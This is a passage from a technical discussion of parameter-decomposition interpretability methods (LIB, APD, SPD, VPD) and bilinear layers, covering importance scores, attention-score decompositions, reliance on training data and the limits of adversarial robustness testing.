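LIB discards a direction if the activations don't vary along it or if it doesn't affect later layers. APD's importance score has nearly the same effect. The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the activation the weight reads, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the value it writes to. So a component scores zero if it reads from a direction with no activation or writes to one that nothing later uses. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* makes this point and adds that components will tend to line up with activations on one side and with gradients on the other. APD is closer in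 this respect to LIB's original global version than to the local one, because it uses derivatives of the network's final output.

The theory behind APD and LIB is also similar. The APD paper describes its method as directly inspired by research on redundant directions in parameter space, including singular learning theory, which the LIB team had also built on. It proposes using random signs to reduce the number of gradient calculations and integrated gradients to make the scores more accurate, both of which LIB had used.

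The main change is that a component can now be redundant on one input and needed on another, whereas LIB gives each layer one fixed set of coordinates for all inputs. A mechanism for legal text can have its own component without displacing a mechanism that every sentence uses, and two features whose directions are 45 degrees apart can each have a component. This removes the two assumptions that most plausibly explain LIB's failure on GPT-2. But rare mechanisms are still at a disadvantage, because a component that matters on one input in a million contributes very little to the average training loss.

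SPD and VPD then stopped using gradients to decide which components matter, because a gradient predicts only the effect of a small change. A reader had raised the same objection to LIB's treatment of attention. The objection still applies to part of VPD, which uses gradients to graph how subcomponents influence each other.

### What resembles the bilinear approach

Sharkey proposed bilinear layers for interpretability, tested them with Pearce and colleagues, and then worked on all three forms of parameter decomposition. The APD paper mentions the bilinear work in one sentence, as an example of analysing parameters without running the network. It doesn't say that any part of APD came from that work.

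Both approaches try to explain how a network computes its features as well as which features it represents. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* goes further and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is not a feature unless the network has a mechanism that handles cats and cars together.

Researchers can apply parameter decomposition to attention layers and ordinary MLPs without retraining the model. The need to retrain was the main practical obstacle to the bilinear method. The APD paper still suggests changing the architecture as an option. It proposes using the method's principles to design networks that are easier to decompose, as an alternative to reducing the compute the method needs.

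Unlike a bilinear layer, an ordinary MLP has no exact table of pairwise contributions. VPD divides each MLP matrix into readable pieces, but the nonlinearity between the matrices acts on the sum of the pieces' outputs, so their effects on the MLP's output don't simply add up. Bushnaq and colleagues report early signs that subcomponents interact in simpler ways than they might have, but say the evidence is far from conclusive.

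For attention scores, by contrast, VPD does give something very like a bilinear tensor. Write x for the residual-stream vector at the current position and y for the one at an earlier position, both after normalisation. A query subcomponent with input direction v and output direction u, and a key subcomponent with directions v′ and u′, together contribute

(v·x)(u·u′)(v′·y)

to the attention score. In this model, a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions also acts between u and u′. The sum over all pairs, including the leftover matrices, is the exact score before the nonlinearity that turns scores into attention. The second layer has 15 × 48 = 720 pairs of subcomponents that matter, which is few enough to search through. This may be why the attention results are the easiest to follow. Attention scores were already products of two linear maps, so nobody had to change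 the network to make them so.

### Training data decides what counts

Millidge and Black found their directions without data, whereas parameter decomposition relies heavily on it. The network's behaviour on training inputs determines which pieces are important, and therefore how the method divides the weights. Using data this way answers the earlier objections to the SVD, but it gives up part of the original appeal of reading weights, which was learning what a network would do on untried inputs.

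Parameter decomposition keeps some of that attraction. Because the components add up to the parameters, even a mechanism that the decomposition's training data never triggers must be somewhere in the sum. It might be in the leftover matrix or spread over subcomponents that seem unimportant. For example, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a digit classifier to respond to a small black diamond. If someone decomposed it using only clean digits, the weights for the diamond would still be in the sum, but nothing in the decomposition's training would gather them in one place.

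Once data has been used to find subcomponents, researchers can also analyse them from the weights alone. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for attention with the term u·u′ above, which measures how strongly a query and a key interact at each distance. The weights don't determine whether two subcomponents normally attract or repel attention, so they also use one fact from the data, the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation, and say that this is cheating slightly.

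Local loss landscape decomposition, also from 2025, looks for low-rank directions in parameter space, a few of which can reconstruct the gradient of a loss that compares the output on one input with a reference output. It uses data and gradients. Sparse weight decomposition, from August 2026, has a variant that uses no data, so not all the later methods returned to using data.

### Objections and replies

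The auxiliary network sees the whole text and chooses, separately for every token, which 2% of the subcomponents to keep. A sceptic could argue that, with so much freedom, a decomposition might reproduce the model's behaviour without dividing the model in a meaningful way. The reply is that the adversary prevents this, because all the other subcomponents must also be harmless in any combination.

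That reply depends on the adversarial results, which are poor beyond about 20 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, unused parts interfere slightly, and an adversary can add up many small effects that would never combine this way in practice. Requiring robustness against that could exclude decompositions we would want to accept. They suggest requiring robustness only to the deletions that someone studying or editing the model might really make.

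This is reasonable, but we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the damage comes from harmless interference and how much from mechanisms that VPD wrongly called unimportant. A more informative test would focus on combinations of subcomponents that are important on other inputs. If we explain one sentence with one set of subcomponents and a second sentence with another, we want the two sets together to work for both. Otherwise the explanations of single sentences can't be combined into an explanation of the model. The researchers propose directing the adversary at such combinations as a future improvement to training.

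Another objection, which the researchers accept, is that a short list of weights is not yet an explanation. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given input, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph without also running the model. The researchers also accept that rank and frequency are stand-ins for simplicity, and that they have no general measure of how complicated a computation is. The description-length argument for APD has the same gap, since it is based on the number of parameters in use, not the steps the network carries out with them.

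Using rank-one subcomponents may also distort the result. If a mechanism has rank two, its two subcomponents make sense only together, but the adversary can remove one and keep the other. This makes the test too strict, and may force VPD to mark both as important on inputs where the whole mechanism could be removed. Grouping subcomponents during training instead of afterwards might solve this, but it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice.

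Parameter decomposition relies on an assumption that the APD paper calls parameter linearity, which is that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights and that we can remove the ones unused on any input without disturbing the rest. The assumption held approximately in the toy networks, and it is consistent with existing theories of how networks compute in superposition. Whether it holds for other networks has to be tested. A model with 67 million parameters is a much better test than a network with 50 neurons, but that test is incomplete so far. Most of the model's behaviour survives random deletions but not deletions chosen by a persistent adversary.
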